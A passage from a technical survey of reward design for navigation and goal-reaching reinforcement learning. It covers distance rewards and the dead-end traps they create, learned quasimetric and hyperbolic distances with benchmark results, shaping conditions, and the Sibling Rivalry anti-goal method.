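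The reward can also penalise a sensible search. Suppose the agent walks 4 m into an empty room, away from the chair, and comes back, taking 16 steps in, 18 turns and 16 steps out. Without discounting, the losses and gains in distance cancel. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 3.7 on the way in and regains only 2.6 on the way back, because later rewards are discounted more. The net loss of 1.1, plus 0.4 from a time penalty of 0.01 per action, is substantial when the success bonus is 2.5, even though the agent could not have known without a map that the room was empty.

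An agent can be penalized while successfully approaching one target object if another is nearer. Suppose the agent sees a chair 5 m ahead while another stands 3 m behind the agent, out of sight. The first metre towards the visible chair increases the distance to the nearest chair from 3 m to 4 m, so the agent receives a negative reward for doing what the designer wants.

The argument for the distance reward is that homes have predictable layouts. Ovens are usually in kitchens, so across many training buildings, an agent looking for an oven will on average get more reward for entering a kitchen than a bedroom. The distance reward can teach this association long before the agent reliably finds ovens. An exploration reward would not teach it, because it is the same for every unexplored room. Once the object is in view, the agent can also connect the distance reward to what it sees, as in the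 point-goal task.

### Evidence from search tasks

The approach that solved point-goal navigation did badly when researchers applied it to objects. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, cite a DD-PPO agent that was rewarded for approaching the target and succeeded in only 6.2% of test episodes, with an SPL of 0.021. Their own agent had no distance term. It received 2.5 for success, lost 0.0001 per step, and earned an exploration reward of

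0.25 × 0.995^t / v,

where t is the time step and v is the number of steps it had already spent in its current 2.5 m cube of the building. Entering a new cube is worth 0.25 at the start of an episode and about 0.06 after 300 steps. This agent succeeded in 24.5% of test episodes, with an SPL of 0.064.

The change of reward does not explain all of the fourfold improvement. Ye and colleagues also gave the agent labels for the objects in its view, a measure of how much of the image the target filled, and six additional prediction tasks to improve its memory. In a related version, removing only the measure of target size cut validation success from 34.4% to 20.3%. Their result shows that an agent can learn to find objects without the distance term, but not that the term does harm.

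The exploration reward also had a drawback, because the agents tended to wander near the target before stopping. Early in an episode, ten new cubes earn as much reward as success, so an agent that has found a chair can earn more by exploring a little longer before it ends the episode.

Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, consider knowledge of the true distance a strong assumption that may not hold outside certain simulators. They instead rewarded the agent according to its estimated distance from the target and from larger objects that tend to be near it, when these were in view. One version estimated the distance from a depth image, and another from how much larger the object had grown in the picture. With the depth version, the strongest of their four agents had a success rate of 77.1%, up from 68% with an earlier reward that ignored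 distance. On longer routes its success rate rose from 52.3% to 69.2%, but its overall SPL fell from 0.265 to 0.150. Most of the other agents also became less efficient, and not all of them succeeded more often. Madhavan and colleagues suspect that the agents spent time around the larger objects before heading for the target.

A more controlled comparison slightly favours the distance term. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the same system with two different rewards, keeping everything else fixed. The agent builds a map with labelled objects as it moves, and a learned policy picks a place on the map to head for. Both rewards included a term for newly explored area. One added a term for getting closer to the target, and the other added a success bonus and a step penalty. The agent succeeded in 85.2% of episodes with an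 SPL of 0.458 when trained with the distance term, compared with 83.8% and 0.433 with the other reward.

Wang and colleagues report in their text that success rose by 0.8 percentage points, but these figures imply 1.4. Either gain is smaller than the sampling error on the difference, which is about 1.6 points for 1,000 test episodes if they are treated as independent. The gain in SPL is more persuasive, and it persisted when they tightened the time limit. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the distance term, because the version without it had two other terms added.

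Other parts of the system had a larger effect on success. A detector better suited to the buildings raised the success rate of a rule-based version from 77.7% to 83.8%. A rule that makes the agent turn after repeated collisions raised the success rate of a learned version from 81.3% to 84.4%. Of 120 failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, 68 came from misidentified objects and 17 from getting stuck in narrow spaces. These narrow spaces are dead ends in the ordinary sense, and the turning rule got agents out of some of them without changing the reward.

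Li and colleagues also object that the change in distance is a purely local signal, which leaves agents prone to short back-and-forth movements. The rewards for approach and retreat cancel, so these movements gain nothing, but they lose very little. With turns of 30°, stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning again takes 14 actions and reduces the total reward by 0.14, while a fully successful episode earns a bonus of 10. An agent that can't tell where the photographed place is therefore has little reason to avoid such movements.

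The proposed remedy is a penalty for distance travelled and for returning to places already visited. It raised SPL from 0.662 to 0.712 and success from 93.4% to 94.0%. Penalizing only distance or only revisits also raised SPL but lowered success to under 92%. The higher SPL indicates more direct routes, but neither measure counts back-and-forth movements.

Li and colleagues describe the revisit penalty in two ways, as a counter that only increases and as a fixed amount that applies while the agent is in a visited cell. They add the change in this quantity to the reward, so the two versions penalize different moves. With the counter, the reward falls each time the agent returns to a visited cell. With the fixed amount, it falls when the agent moves from a new cell to a visited one, rises by the same amount when the agent next reaches a new cell, and doesn't change when the agent moves between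 visited cells.

### Changing the reward during training

If the distance term helps mainly early in training, a designer can multiply it by a weight that gradually falls from 1 to 0. By the end, the agent learns only from the success bonus and the time penalty, so distance no longer affects which search strategy scores best.

There is little reason to fade the distance term in point-goal navigation. Wijmans and colleagues kept it for all 2.5 billion steps and still came within a few per cent of the shortest path. The potential benefit is larger in object-goal navigation, because fading also removes the loss from searching an empty room. At w = 0.1, the 4 m visit in the earlier example reduces the distance reward by about 0.1 instead of 1.1.

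The weight on the distance reward should fall gradually, and only once the agent often succeeds. If an agent 10 m from its goal expects to earn 10 for covering the distance and 2.5 for arriving, removing the distance reward all at once leaves it with only 2.5. Even good actions will then earn less than the agent estimated, until its estimates adjust. If it rarely succeeds, it will also have almost no reward left to learn from.

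Ye and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence, because they removed a different helpful term, the exploration reward. Their *tethered* agent has two policies that share a memory. At first, the exploring policy chooses the actions. The second policy learns from the same episodes using only the success reward, with a correction because the exploring policy chose the actions. The second policy then chooses the actions for the last 25 million of about 125 million training frames.

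| Training on the success reward | Validation success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None, exploration reward throughout | 30.8% | 0.076 |
| Direct switch of a single policy | 23.1% | 0.084 |
| Tethered second policy | 26.6% | 0.098 |

Removing the exploration reward made the agent's routes more efficient but lowered its success rate, and preparing the second policy in advance reduced that drop. After further training with imperfect object labels, the tethered agent had a test success rate of 21.1% and an SPL of 0.081, compared with 24.5% and 0.064 for the exploring agent. Fading out a distance term could lead to the same trade-off.

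Li and colleagues train with the distance term first and add the penalties for travel and revisiting only once the agent makes steady progress. An untrained agent that is penalised for every metre it travels can do best by standing still, since it has not yet learned that moving leads to success.

Given the arguments on both sides of the object-goal dispute, another possible schedule is to switch rewards within the episode, rewarding exploration until the target first comes into view and the change in distance from then on. The distance term should stay on even when the target goes out of view. If it applied only while the target was visible, the agent could approach a chair, turn around, walk away without penalty and approach again, collecting the same reward each time.

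## Learning the distance from experience

An agent without a map can estimate its distance to the goal by learning from past trips. This *learned distance* predicts how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. Because it counts steps instead of metres, it can reflect walls or a car's turning circle without the designer having to model them. Jiang and Qin's agent, which eventually found its way out of a dead end, used a learned distance. But if the estimate is too low between two points on opposite sides of a wall, it creates the same trap as straight-line distance.

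### Average steps and fewest steps

*Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen and colleagues, 2020) estimates the average number of steps the current policy takes to get from one state to another. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the fewest steps any policy could take.

The two numbers can differ greatly. In the folded corridor, the far corner is 6 steps from the start, but the random walker that goes left 80% of the time takes about 930,000 steps on average to get there. Such a policy would almost never reach the corner within an episode, so there would be almost no examples from which to estimate the trip's length.

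The minimum action distance, which is the fewest steps that could reach the goal, can mislead when outcomes are random because it ignores how likely each step is to work. Suppose a four-legged robot clears a gap once in every 100 jumps, and crossing by a bridge takes 20 steps. The minimum action distance counts the jump as one step, so a reward based on it would keep the robot at the edge of the gap. An average over the robot's own attempts would put the jump at about 100 steps, so the bridge would look shorter.

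### Joining short trips

Suppose four places, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, one step apart, and the agent has recorded two episodes:

- A, B, A, B, C
- C, B, C, D

Neither episode goes from A to D, but the *triangle inequality* lets the agent combine them. It requires that going from x to z is never longer than going through a third place y:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

Each recorded move shows that two places are at most one step apart, so the distance from A to D is at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is correct. Averaging the recorded step counts overestimates the distance because it includes steps the agent spent going back. In the first episode, the agent took 4 and 2 steps to reach C from its two visits to A, an average of 3. In the second, it took 3 and 1 steps to reach D from its two visits to C, an average of 2. Adding these averages gives 5 steps from A to D.

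The episodes contain moves back from B to A and from C to B, but none from D to C. D might be at the bottom of a ledge that the robot can drop off but not climb. A *quasimetric* allows for this because the distance from A to D may differ from the distance from D to A, though it still obeys the triangle inequality.

A neural network can be designed so that the distances it computes always obey the triangle inequality. In Steccanella and colleagues' simplest version, the network represents each state as a list of numbers, and the distance depends only on the amounts by which the first state's numbers exceed the second's. It is a weighted average of the largest excess and the mean excess. With equal weights, the distance from (3, 1) to (1, 2) is 1.5, because the excesses are 2 and 0. In the other direction the excesses are 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.75.

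### How the main methods train the estimate

**Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL).** *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023), by Wang, Torralba, Isola and Zhang, proves that the quasimetrics are exactly the functions that can be the optimal cost of reaching every goal from every state. The costs under an ordinary policy may break the triangle inequality. QRL therefore searches only among quasimetrics. It makes the average distance d(s, g) as large as possible, subject to

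d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded move from s to s′.

This is like treating states as beads, joining them with a thread of length 1 for each recorded move, and pulling the beads apart until the threads are taut. The distance between two beads is then the length of the shortest chain of threads between them. In the example, A and D end up 3 apart. Nothing in the data limits the distance from D back to A, so training raises it as high as the network allows. QRL assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

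**Contrastive learning.** Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turn the problem into one of matching. For each recorded state sᵢ and action aᵢ, the algorithm picks a place gᵢ that the agent reached later in the same episode. The number of steps between them is random, with an average of 100 when γ = 0.99. The algorithm then trains the distance to tell which state and action in a batch led to gᵢ, by maximising the average of

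log [ exp(−d(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(sⱼ, aⱼ, gᵢ)) ].

This makes d small for places reached later in the same episode and large for places from other episodes. With a quasimetric network, the learned distance is −log E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps the data-collecting policy takes to arrive. If that policy arrives in 10 steps half of the time and otherwise never does, then with γ = 0.99 the distance is about the same as for a trip that always takes 79 steps. The distance therefore accounts for failures, but it reflects the policy that collected the data rather than the best one.

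Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, start from this distance and shorten it. *Path relaxation* replaces the distance from x to z with the smallest total distance through any waypoint y. A quasimetric network does this automatically. They also require that choosing an action takes no time and that the distance after an action agrees with the distances from the states it can lead to. They prove that repeating these corrections leads to the optimal distance, even when outcomes are random, if the data cover every state and action.

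**Minimum action distance.** Steccanella and colleagues use the step counts within each episode directly. For states i and j of an episode, they minimise

(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) / (j − i) − 1)²,

where the division stops long trips from dominating. The recorded count is only an upper limit, because the agent may have wandered. For the pair A and C alone, with recorded counts of 4 and 2, this term gives a distance of 2.4. They add a penalty for exceeding any recorded count, which pulls the estimate towards 2, and another term that pushes randomly chosen pairs of states apart.

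**Multistep quasimetric learning.** An estimate that advances one step at a time has to pass information through thousands of updates in a large maze. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take a waypoint w that the agent reached k steps later and train the distance so that, on average,

exp(−d(s, a, g)) = γ^k exp(−d(w, g)).

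The distance to the goal is then the length of k steps plus the distance from the waypoint to the goal. The waypoint is the next state in 20% of cases and otherwise about 20 steps ahead on average. In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, this mixture gave 26.5% success, compared with 0% when the waypoint was always the next state and 1.7% when it was always 50 steps ahead.

Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) point out in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* that QRL limits the learned distance only along recorded moves, so the network has to guess how the distance changes along all others. EikHiQRL, a method by Giammarino and Qureshi (2026), extends beyond recorded moves by requiring the distance to change at the same rate everywhere. This requirement assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction, and it does not indicate where the walls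 are.

Yamada and colleagues' method, ReQRL, keeps QRL's aim of making distances large but replaces its limits with two conditions. Away from walls, the best displacement the agent can achieve in k steps must lower the distance by exactly one unit, where a unit stands for k steps. At a wall, with ν the direction pointing into it, the distance must satisfy

ν · ∇d ≥ 0,

so pressing into the wall cannot lower it. This condition rules out the basic trap. In the folded corridor's dead end, straight-line distance falls as the agent presses towards the goal, which breaks the condition. Shortest-path distance does not change, because the way out runs along the wall.

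ReQRL's condition covers several steps at a time, which matters for cars. A car cannot slide sideways, but it can end up slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. A condition on immediate movements would not constrain how the distance may change in that direction, whereas ReQRL's does because it includes the result of the whole manoeuvre.

### Results in mazes

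Researchers have compared most of these methods on OGBench, a collection of mazes with fixed datasets. The agent learns only from the data, without practising in the maze. The *navigate* data come from a noisy expert travelling to random goals, the *stitch* data contain only short trips that the agent must join, and the *explore* data come from random movement. The table gives the success rates that Yamada and colleagues report and, in brackets, the share of time steps in which the agent was touching a wall.

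| Robot, maze and data | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant, navigate | 0% (14%) | 56% (6%) | 77% (4%) |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0% (16%) | 41% (7%) | 67% (4%) |
| Ant, large, explore | 0% (19%) | 9% (11%) | 83% (1%) |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 1% (25%) | 80% (11%) | 86% (7%) |

The comparison with EikHiQRL is more informative because the two methods share most of their architecture, including a high-level policy that sets waypoints. With the explore data, ReQRL succeeded more often and touched walls less, which suggests that the local conditions help the agent find its way when the data contain few purposeful trips. In giant mazes with a simulated car, ReQRL reached 60% on navigate data and EikHiQRL reached 13%. A quasimetric is not essential, though, since GAS, which joins trips with a graph, scored 72% and 92% on the ant's stitch and explore data in the table, beating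 ReQRL on both.

Zheng and colleagues built a still larger "colossal" maze, 24 by 18 blocks, which can take an ant 4,000 steps to cross. Their method, trained on trips of only 4 metres, succeeded in 27.6% of episodes, while none of seven other methods exceeded 0.5%.

Steccanella and colleagues tested the distance more directly. Their planner tried random action sequences in the true simulator and used the learned distance to measure progress, so a good policy could not make up for a poor estimate. Their main method had the highest success rate in six of seven mazes. With a simulated ant and random data, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 49% for QRL and 1% for a method that required distances to be the same in both directions.

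A learned distance can still resemble straight-line distance, even when the method never received that distance as a reward. Zheng and colleagues drew heat maps of the distances that several methods had learned in one ant maze, and the maps for GCIQL and CMD looked this way. CMD uses a quasimetric network, so obeying the triangle inequality is not enough for an agent to learn where the walls are.

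### The estimate depends on where the agent has been

An agent needs a good distance to escape a trap, but it can learn that distance only from the places it visits. If it has never gone through a gap, no recorded move joins the two sides. QRL's objective then pushes them apart, as it did with the return from D to A, and the learned distance is the same as if a wall filled the gap. A reward based on this distance gives the agent no reason to try the gap, so it never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

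The network can also make the opposite error and underestimate a distance. Two positions on either side of a thin partition have almost the same coordinates, and neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Unless the data show clearly enough that the trip between them is long, the network may assign them a small distance. The agent then heads for the partition, as it would with a straight-line reward. Its failed attempts to get through may correct the estimate, but only if the algorithm learns from failures as well as successful moves.

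Yamada and colleagues' wall condition reduces the second error but can still produce the first. The method estimates the walls from a map of the positions in the data, filling in small holes, so a doorway the agent never used will appear as part of the wall.

The mathematical guarantees all assume that the agent already has enough data. QRL's guarantee requires enough recorded moves and enough pairs of states. Myers and colleagues' proof requires data covering every state and action, and Zheng and colleagues assume the same coverage to prove that their policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. The OGBench results have a similar limitation, because the datasets already cover the mazes. The results show that an agent can work out a long route from experience on both sides of a wall, but not that an agent trapped on one side will explore enough to gain that experience. A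 designer who starts without data needs a separate exploration method, at least until the agent has passed through every opening it will need.

### Paying for progress along a graph of visited places

*Learning to Visually Navigate in Photorealistic Environments Without any Supervision* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2020) separates exploration from navigation. The agent moves through scanned houses using only a colour camera, without a map or position sensor. A photograph specifies each goal.

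First, an agent moves at random, and a network learns to recognise whether two images came from moments at most five steps apart. Next, a policy learns to explore, earning a bonus each time its view differs enough from everything in its memory. The agent stores that view as a new place and links places it visits one after the other, which produces a graph of the house. Finally, a second policy learns to travel to places chosen from this graph. If lₜ is the shortest distance to the goal along the graph at time t, the agent earns

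max(0, min over earlier times of l − lₜ).

The agent receives this reward only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before in the episode. Unlike a bonus for every approach, this does not reward pacing back and forth, and the total cannot exceed the starting distance as long as the graph stays the same. The agent can also leave a wrong room without a penalty. But the reward depends on the closest distance so far, so an agent that cannot infer this distance from its memory will see the same move rewarded at one moment and not at another.

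Across eight houses, the graph reward gave a mean SPL of 33.4%, compared with 30.1% for a sparse reward given only on arrival. The graph reward did better in seven houses, but in the eighth it scored 24.5% and the sparse reward 32.9%. Its advantage grew with the distance to the goal, as expected if the graph guides the agent on trips that random behaviour rarely completes. Each evaluation began with 1,000 steps of exploration from the front door. The agent trained separately in each house, so the results don't show how well it would do in unfamiliar buildings.

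An earlier form of the exploration reward, which varied continuously with how new a view seemed, also created a trap. Agents found a spot where the view was just familiar enough not to be stored in memory, and kept collecting almost the full threshold value at every step. Giving agents a fixed bonus only when they stored a new place removed this behaviour.

### Why a learned distance can still point at a wall

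The word "distance" has two meanings in this research. One is a length in the world, such as straight-line or shortest-path distance. The other is the distance between two *representations*, the lists of numbers a network produces to describe states. In a *flat* representation, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the lists, which need not match straight-line distance in the maze. For example, if a network described each point of the folded corridor by how far along the passage it lies, the flat distance between two descriptions would be the length of the route. The network has to learn such a representation.

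Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, tested how well networks learn distance from experience. They trained simulated ants by contrastive learning in a U-shaped maze, where distant goals lie at the far end of the other arm. Half the agents used a flat representation and the other half used a *hyperbolic* one, a curved space whose volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. All networks had 16 layers, and each group had ten training runs.

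The space is curved because routes through a maze resemble a tree. Suppose three corridors, each one unit long, meet at a junction. Their ends are 2 units apart along the corridors, and each is 1 unit from the junction. No flat space can reproduce these distances exactly, however many dimensions it has, because the junction would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs of ends at once. Hyperbolic space can match them as closely as desired if all the distances are scaled up enough. Klein and colleagues checked their maze for this tree structure and found that route distances became more tree-like over longer trips, while straight-line distances became less tree-like.

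They then took three measurements of the *critic*, which here is the negative distance between the representation of a state-action pair and that of a goal.

1. They compared the critic's distances with route distances over 20,000 pairs of states and goals, spread evenly over routes of up to about 51 units. The hyperbolic critics ranked the pairs more accurately. This alone is weak evidence, because straight-line distance also tends to grow with the length of the route.
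2. They compared pairs with nearly the same straight-line distance but routes that differed by at least 10 units. A critic that had only learned straight-line distance would be right about half of the time. Over 81,007 such comparisons, the hyperbolic critics picked the longer route more often than the flat ones did.
3. They calculated the direction in which moving the ant's body would most improve the critic's score, using goals whose routes were at least 24 units long and more than 2.5 times the straight-line distance. The flat critics tended to point straight at the wall. The hyperbolic critics did not show this bias.

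These ants received no reward for reducing straight-line distance, but the network's estimate recreated the trap, so replacing a distance reward with contrastive learning does not guarantee avoiding it. A designer who can compute route lengths for a sample of positions can repeat the second measurement before trusting a learned distance. The third measurement is more artificial because it changes the ant's position while holding its action and the rest of its body state fixed.

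A flat representation can also improve with a deeper network. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Kevin Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Klein and colleagues report that flat agents in a related ant maze learned the structure of the route only when their networks were deep, and suggest that such agents use part of this depth to unfold the maze. In the same maze, a hyperbolic agent with 4 layers matched flat agents with 16 or 32.

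Deeper networks helped less reliably when agents learned from fixed data. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two OGBench mazes and moderately improved it in a third. Klein and colleagues' hyperbolic agents did better than their own flat agents in all three mazes. With an ant in the giant maze, success rose from 16.9% to 38.7%. Changing only the critic gave 28.0%, so part of the gain came from also changing the policy network.

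In a U-shaped maze with a simulated humanoid, a flat agent ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal area and fell, which ended the episode. Kevin Wang and colleagues had seen a similar vault with a 256-layer network and presented it as a new ability. Klein and colleagues consider it undesirable because the agent reaches the goal without learning to stand there. The shortest route on a floor plan may also not be the shortest one available to the agent, since the wall blocked walking but not jumping. If crossing the wall is not acceptable, the designer has to forbid it in the simulator or the success test.

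Hyperbolic agents walked round the corner instead. With 64 layers, they spent about 240 steps of an episode at the goal, compared with about 100 for the 1,024-layer flat agents, and they trained more than 12 times faster. Much of the difference in time at the goal seems to come from better walking rather than better route-finding. The 16-layer flat agents usually fell within 90 steps, even when the goal was in the corridor where they started, and goals behind the inner wall remained difficult for both kinds of agent.

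The curvature also has to suit the task. In an open arena, where every route is straight, the humanoid performed worse with the default curvature but not with an almost flat space. In the mazes, the same near-flat setting removed the improvement that the default curvature had brought. An ant pushing a ball did better with the curved space even in an open arena, with no walls to go around. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is because the ant has to take curved paths to get behind the ball.

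Hyperbolic distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a ledge that the agent can only drop off. Quasimetric networks can, but Kevin Wang and colleagues found that a quasimetric contrastive agent did poorly in mazes. That agent used CMD, the method whose heat map resembled straight-line distance. Since Zheng's and Yamada's groups both got good maze results with quasimetric networks, the agent's poor results probably come more from its training objective than from the quasimetric. Klein and colleagues propose combining hyperbolic and quasimetric geometry but have not tested this.

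### When a distance reward should not slow learning

If a designer uses a learned distance as a potential, errors in the distance don't change the best policy, though they may still slow learning. Plappert and colleagues (2018) found that goal-conditioned agents learned robotic manipulation tasks much less well with dense rewards than with sparse ones. They argued that simple distances are awkward to use when a state includes rotations, and that dense rewards push the agent towards particular strategies that may be poor.

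Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, conjecture that a potential can only speed up learning, never slow it, if it is nowhere below the true optimal value. The agent in their setting loses 1 per step until it arrives. A 2024 version of the work, *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, gives the potential as

φ = −(1 − γ^(d/η)) / (1 − γ),

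where d is a distance to the goal and η is the distance the agent covers in one step. The optimal value has the same form, with the true number of steps in place of d/η. The condition therefore holds whenever d/η underestimates the number of steps. Valieva and Banerjee prove that the optimal values of the shaped task then still obey the triangle inequality, so a quasimetric network can represent them.

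They tested the idea on 12 manipulation tasks. With one type of network, a potential based on the angle between the achieved and desired states clearly helped on four tasks and hurt on none. With a second type, it helped on several tasks but made performance clearly worse on one and slightly worse on another, which they attribute to not retuning η. Using minus the raw distance as the potential often violated the condition, and it slowed learning on six tasks with the first network. Using minus the distance directly as the reward at every step did significantly worse than the sparse reward on all 12 tasks, which may explain the earlier negative finding. Because they chose η by how well the agents learned, the tests are somewhat biased in favour of the conjecture.

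None of the tasks was a maze, where the condition does not prevent traps. Straight-line distance always satisfies the condition because it never exceeds shortest-path distance. In the folded corridor with γ = 0.99, it gives the dead end a potential of −2.0 and the start −4.4, while the true values are −19.8 and −16.5. Both potentials are above the true values, as the condition requires, but they rank the dead end above the start. An agent guided by them would have to spend time correcting this order.

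Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a straight-line potential slowed learning on one wall task, but the result is inconclusive because the condition did not hold. Their goal reward was positive and their potential negative, so the potential was below the true value. For a learned distance, the condition favours estimating the fewest possible steps, because an average over a wandering policy is usually too high. The condition does not rule out an estimate that is too low across a wall, so the designer still has to compare learned distances with known routes.

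## Sibling Rivalry: using a second rollout to push the agent out of a trap

Replacing straight-line distance with a better measure requires either a map or experience from beyond the trap. *Sibling Rivalry*, which Trott and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires neither because it keeps the straight-line distance. It runs every episode twice and rewards each attempt for ending far from where the other ended. If most attempts finish in the same dead end, an attempt that stops somewhere else now gets a larger reward.

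### The method step by step

Trott and colleagues introduce the idea on their toy circular track, where agents settled at one point short of the goal. They first marked this point by hand as an *anti-goal*, which meant the agent received more reward the farther from it the agent ended. The agent then quickly learned to reach the goal. But a designer must find the trap before placing an anti-goal by hand, and a fixed anti-goal can create a new trap. Sibling Rivalry instead takes the anti-goal from the agent's latest behaviour.

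1. Draw a start and a goal, and run the current policy twice. These *sibling rollouts* usually end in different places, because the policy chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities.
2. Give each rollout its sibling's final state as the anti-goal ḡ. A rollout that reached the goal g earns 1. One that ended at any other state s earns

   min(0, d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g)).

3. Find out which rollout ended closer to the goal. Always learn from the farther one. Learn from the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a distance ε of each other. This ε is the *inclusion threshold*.
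4. Collect several pairs, then update the policy with an on-policy algorithm such as PPO.

The reward for a failed rollout is the usual distance penalty plus the distance from the anti-goal, capped at 0. Because of the cap, a failure always scores less than a success, however far apart the siblings end.

When both rollouts fail, step 3 often discards the one that ended closer to the goal. Training on a distance reward makes the policy end closer to the goal more often, so the closer rollout shows where the policy is likely to settle. Its final state is useful as an example of a state to avoid, but training on the rollout could pull the policy into the trap.

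The critic, which estimates returns, takes the state, the goal and the anti-goal as inputs, so it can compare an episode with others that had the same anti-goal. The policy takes only the state and the goal, which lets the trained agent run without a sibling.

The method adds about 50 lines of code to an existing training program. Its main drawback is the extra simulation time, since it runs two episodes for each start and goal and may discard one of them. It also needs complete episodes between updates, because the anti-goal is unknown until the sibling episode has finished.

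### The reward in the folded corridor

In the folded corridor, the goal is at (0, 2) and the dead end is at (0, 0). The table shows the reward for an episode whose sibling ended in the dead end.

| Episode ends at | Distance to the goal | Distance to the sibling's end | Plain distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| (2, 0) | 2.83 | 2.00 | −2.83 | −0.83 |
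| (6, 0) | 6.32 | 6.00 | −6.32 | −0.32 |
| Far corner (10, 0) | 10.20 | 10.00 | −10.20 | −0.20 |
| Start of the upper passage (10, 2) | 10.00 | 10.20 | −10.00 | 0 |
| Goal (0, 2) | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

As the agent moves from the dead end to the far corner, the plain reward falls all the way, while the new one rises. The new reward rises by 1.17 over the first 2 units and by only 0.63 over the next 8.

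Close to the wall, training with the plain reward reduces the scatter of the end positions, but training with a sibling in the dead end increases it. An episode that ends a short distance x from the sibling scores about −2 + x − x²/4, so ending slightly farther away raises the score.

To see why the method also discards rollouts, suppose that every episode ends either in the dead end or at the far corner.

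| This episode ends at | Reward if the sibling ended in the dead end | Reward if the sibling ended at the far corner |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | −2.00 | 0 |
| Far corner | −0.20 | −10.20 |

The corner scores better than the dead end when the sibling is in the dead end, but the dead end scores better, and by a much wider margin, when the sibling is at the corner. If the agent learned from every rollout, this second comparison would keep drawing it back to the dead end. The selection rule removes the comparison for any ε below 10. The dead-end rollout finished closer to the goal than its sibling and 10 units away from it, so the agent does not learn from that rollout.

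Once the agent is round the corner, the reward is flat if its sibling ended in the dead end. Every point in the upper passage is closer to the goal than to the dead end, so any failed episode that ends there scores 0. When both siblings end in the upper passage, the reward again favours ending closer to the goal. If they stop at (7, 2) and (4, 2), they are 3 units apart and earn −4 and −1. The agent can learn from this difference only if ε is above 3, because otherwise it discards the episode that ended at (4, 2).

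The threshold therefore has to be low enough to discard dead-end episodes when a sibling escapes, but not so low that it also discards episodes that make real progress.

### Results in two mazes

Trott and colleagues first tested the method in a 10 × 10 point maze in which exactly one route connects any two squares. The start was near the bottom left corner and the goal near the top right. The agent received its own coordinates and the goal's but could not see the walls, and it had 50 moves to get within 0.15 units of the goal. PPO with the plain distance reward never reached the goal, even with a bonus for keeping its actions random, so ordinary randomness was not enough to get it out of the trap.

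With Sibling Rivalry, PPO found the goal in all five runs. Plots from early in training of where its episodes ended show it moving from one local optimum to a better one without staying in any of them.

The second maze was U-shaped, and the agent was a simulated four-legged ant. A high-level policy set a new target position every 20 steps, and a low-level policy moved the legs. Every method trained the low-level policy the same way, so the comparison concerns only how they chose targets. All the goals lay at the far end of the U, so the agent could not practise on easier ones along the way.

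The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each method found the goal.

| Method | Reward | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Plain distance | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | Distance with anti-goal | 5 | 5 |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | Sparse | 1 | 2 |
| DDPG with hindsight relabelling | Sparse | 1 | 3 |

The curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that a separate network predicts badly. A related bonus, random network distillation, never led the agent to the goal in the point maze. In the ant maze, three runs with hindsight relabelling found the goal, but they found it late and did not reach a high success rate.

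The first two rows give the strongest evidence because both agents used PPO and the same distance. The methods in the other comparisons differ in several ways at once, since the competing methods received only the sparse reward and hindsight relabelling also used a different algorithm.

Trott and colleagues added a baseline called the Grid Oracle, which divides the floor into regions and supplements the sparse reward with a bonus for the number of regions the agent visits in an episode. This is an obvious remedy when coordinates are available, and it helped agents find the goal slightly sooner than Sibling Rivalry did. But it solved both mazes less consistently. An agent can earn the bonus by visiting regions irrelevant to the goal, and the bonus continues after the agent has learned the way. With Sibling Rivalry, the extra reward fades as the agent starts to succeed.

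### Two traps without walls

The method also works in the picture-copying task mentioned earlier, where PPO with the plain distance reward learns to stop switching cells on. The agent starts on a random cell of a blank 13 × 13 grid and has 50 steps to copy a target picture exactly. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or switch the current cell on or off. The distance is the number of cells that differ from the target.

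With the anti-goal included, only the cells that the sibling got wrong affect the reward. A mistake in a cell that the sibling got right adds 1 to the distance from the goal and 1 to the distance from the sibling, so the two cancel. Among the cells that the sibling got wrong, the rollout gains 1 for each it gets right and loses 1 for each it also gets wrong. The total cannot exceed 0.

Suppose the target has 10 cells on and the sibling left the grid blank.

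| What the agent does | Plain distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the grid blank | −10 | −10 |
| Switches on one wrong cell | −11 | −10 |
| Switches on one right cell | −9 | −8 |
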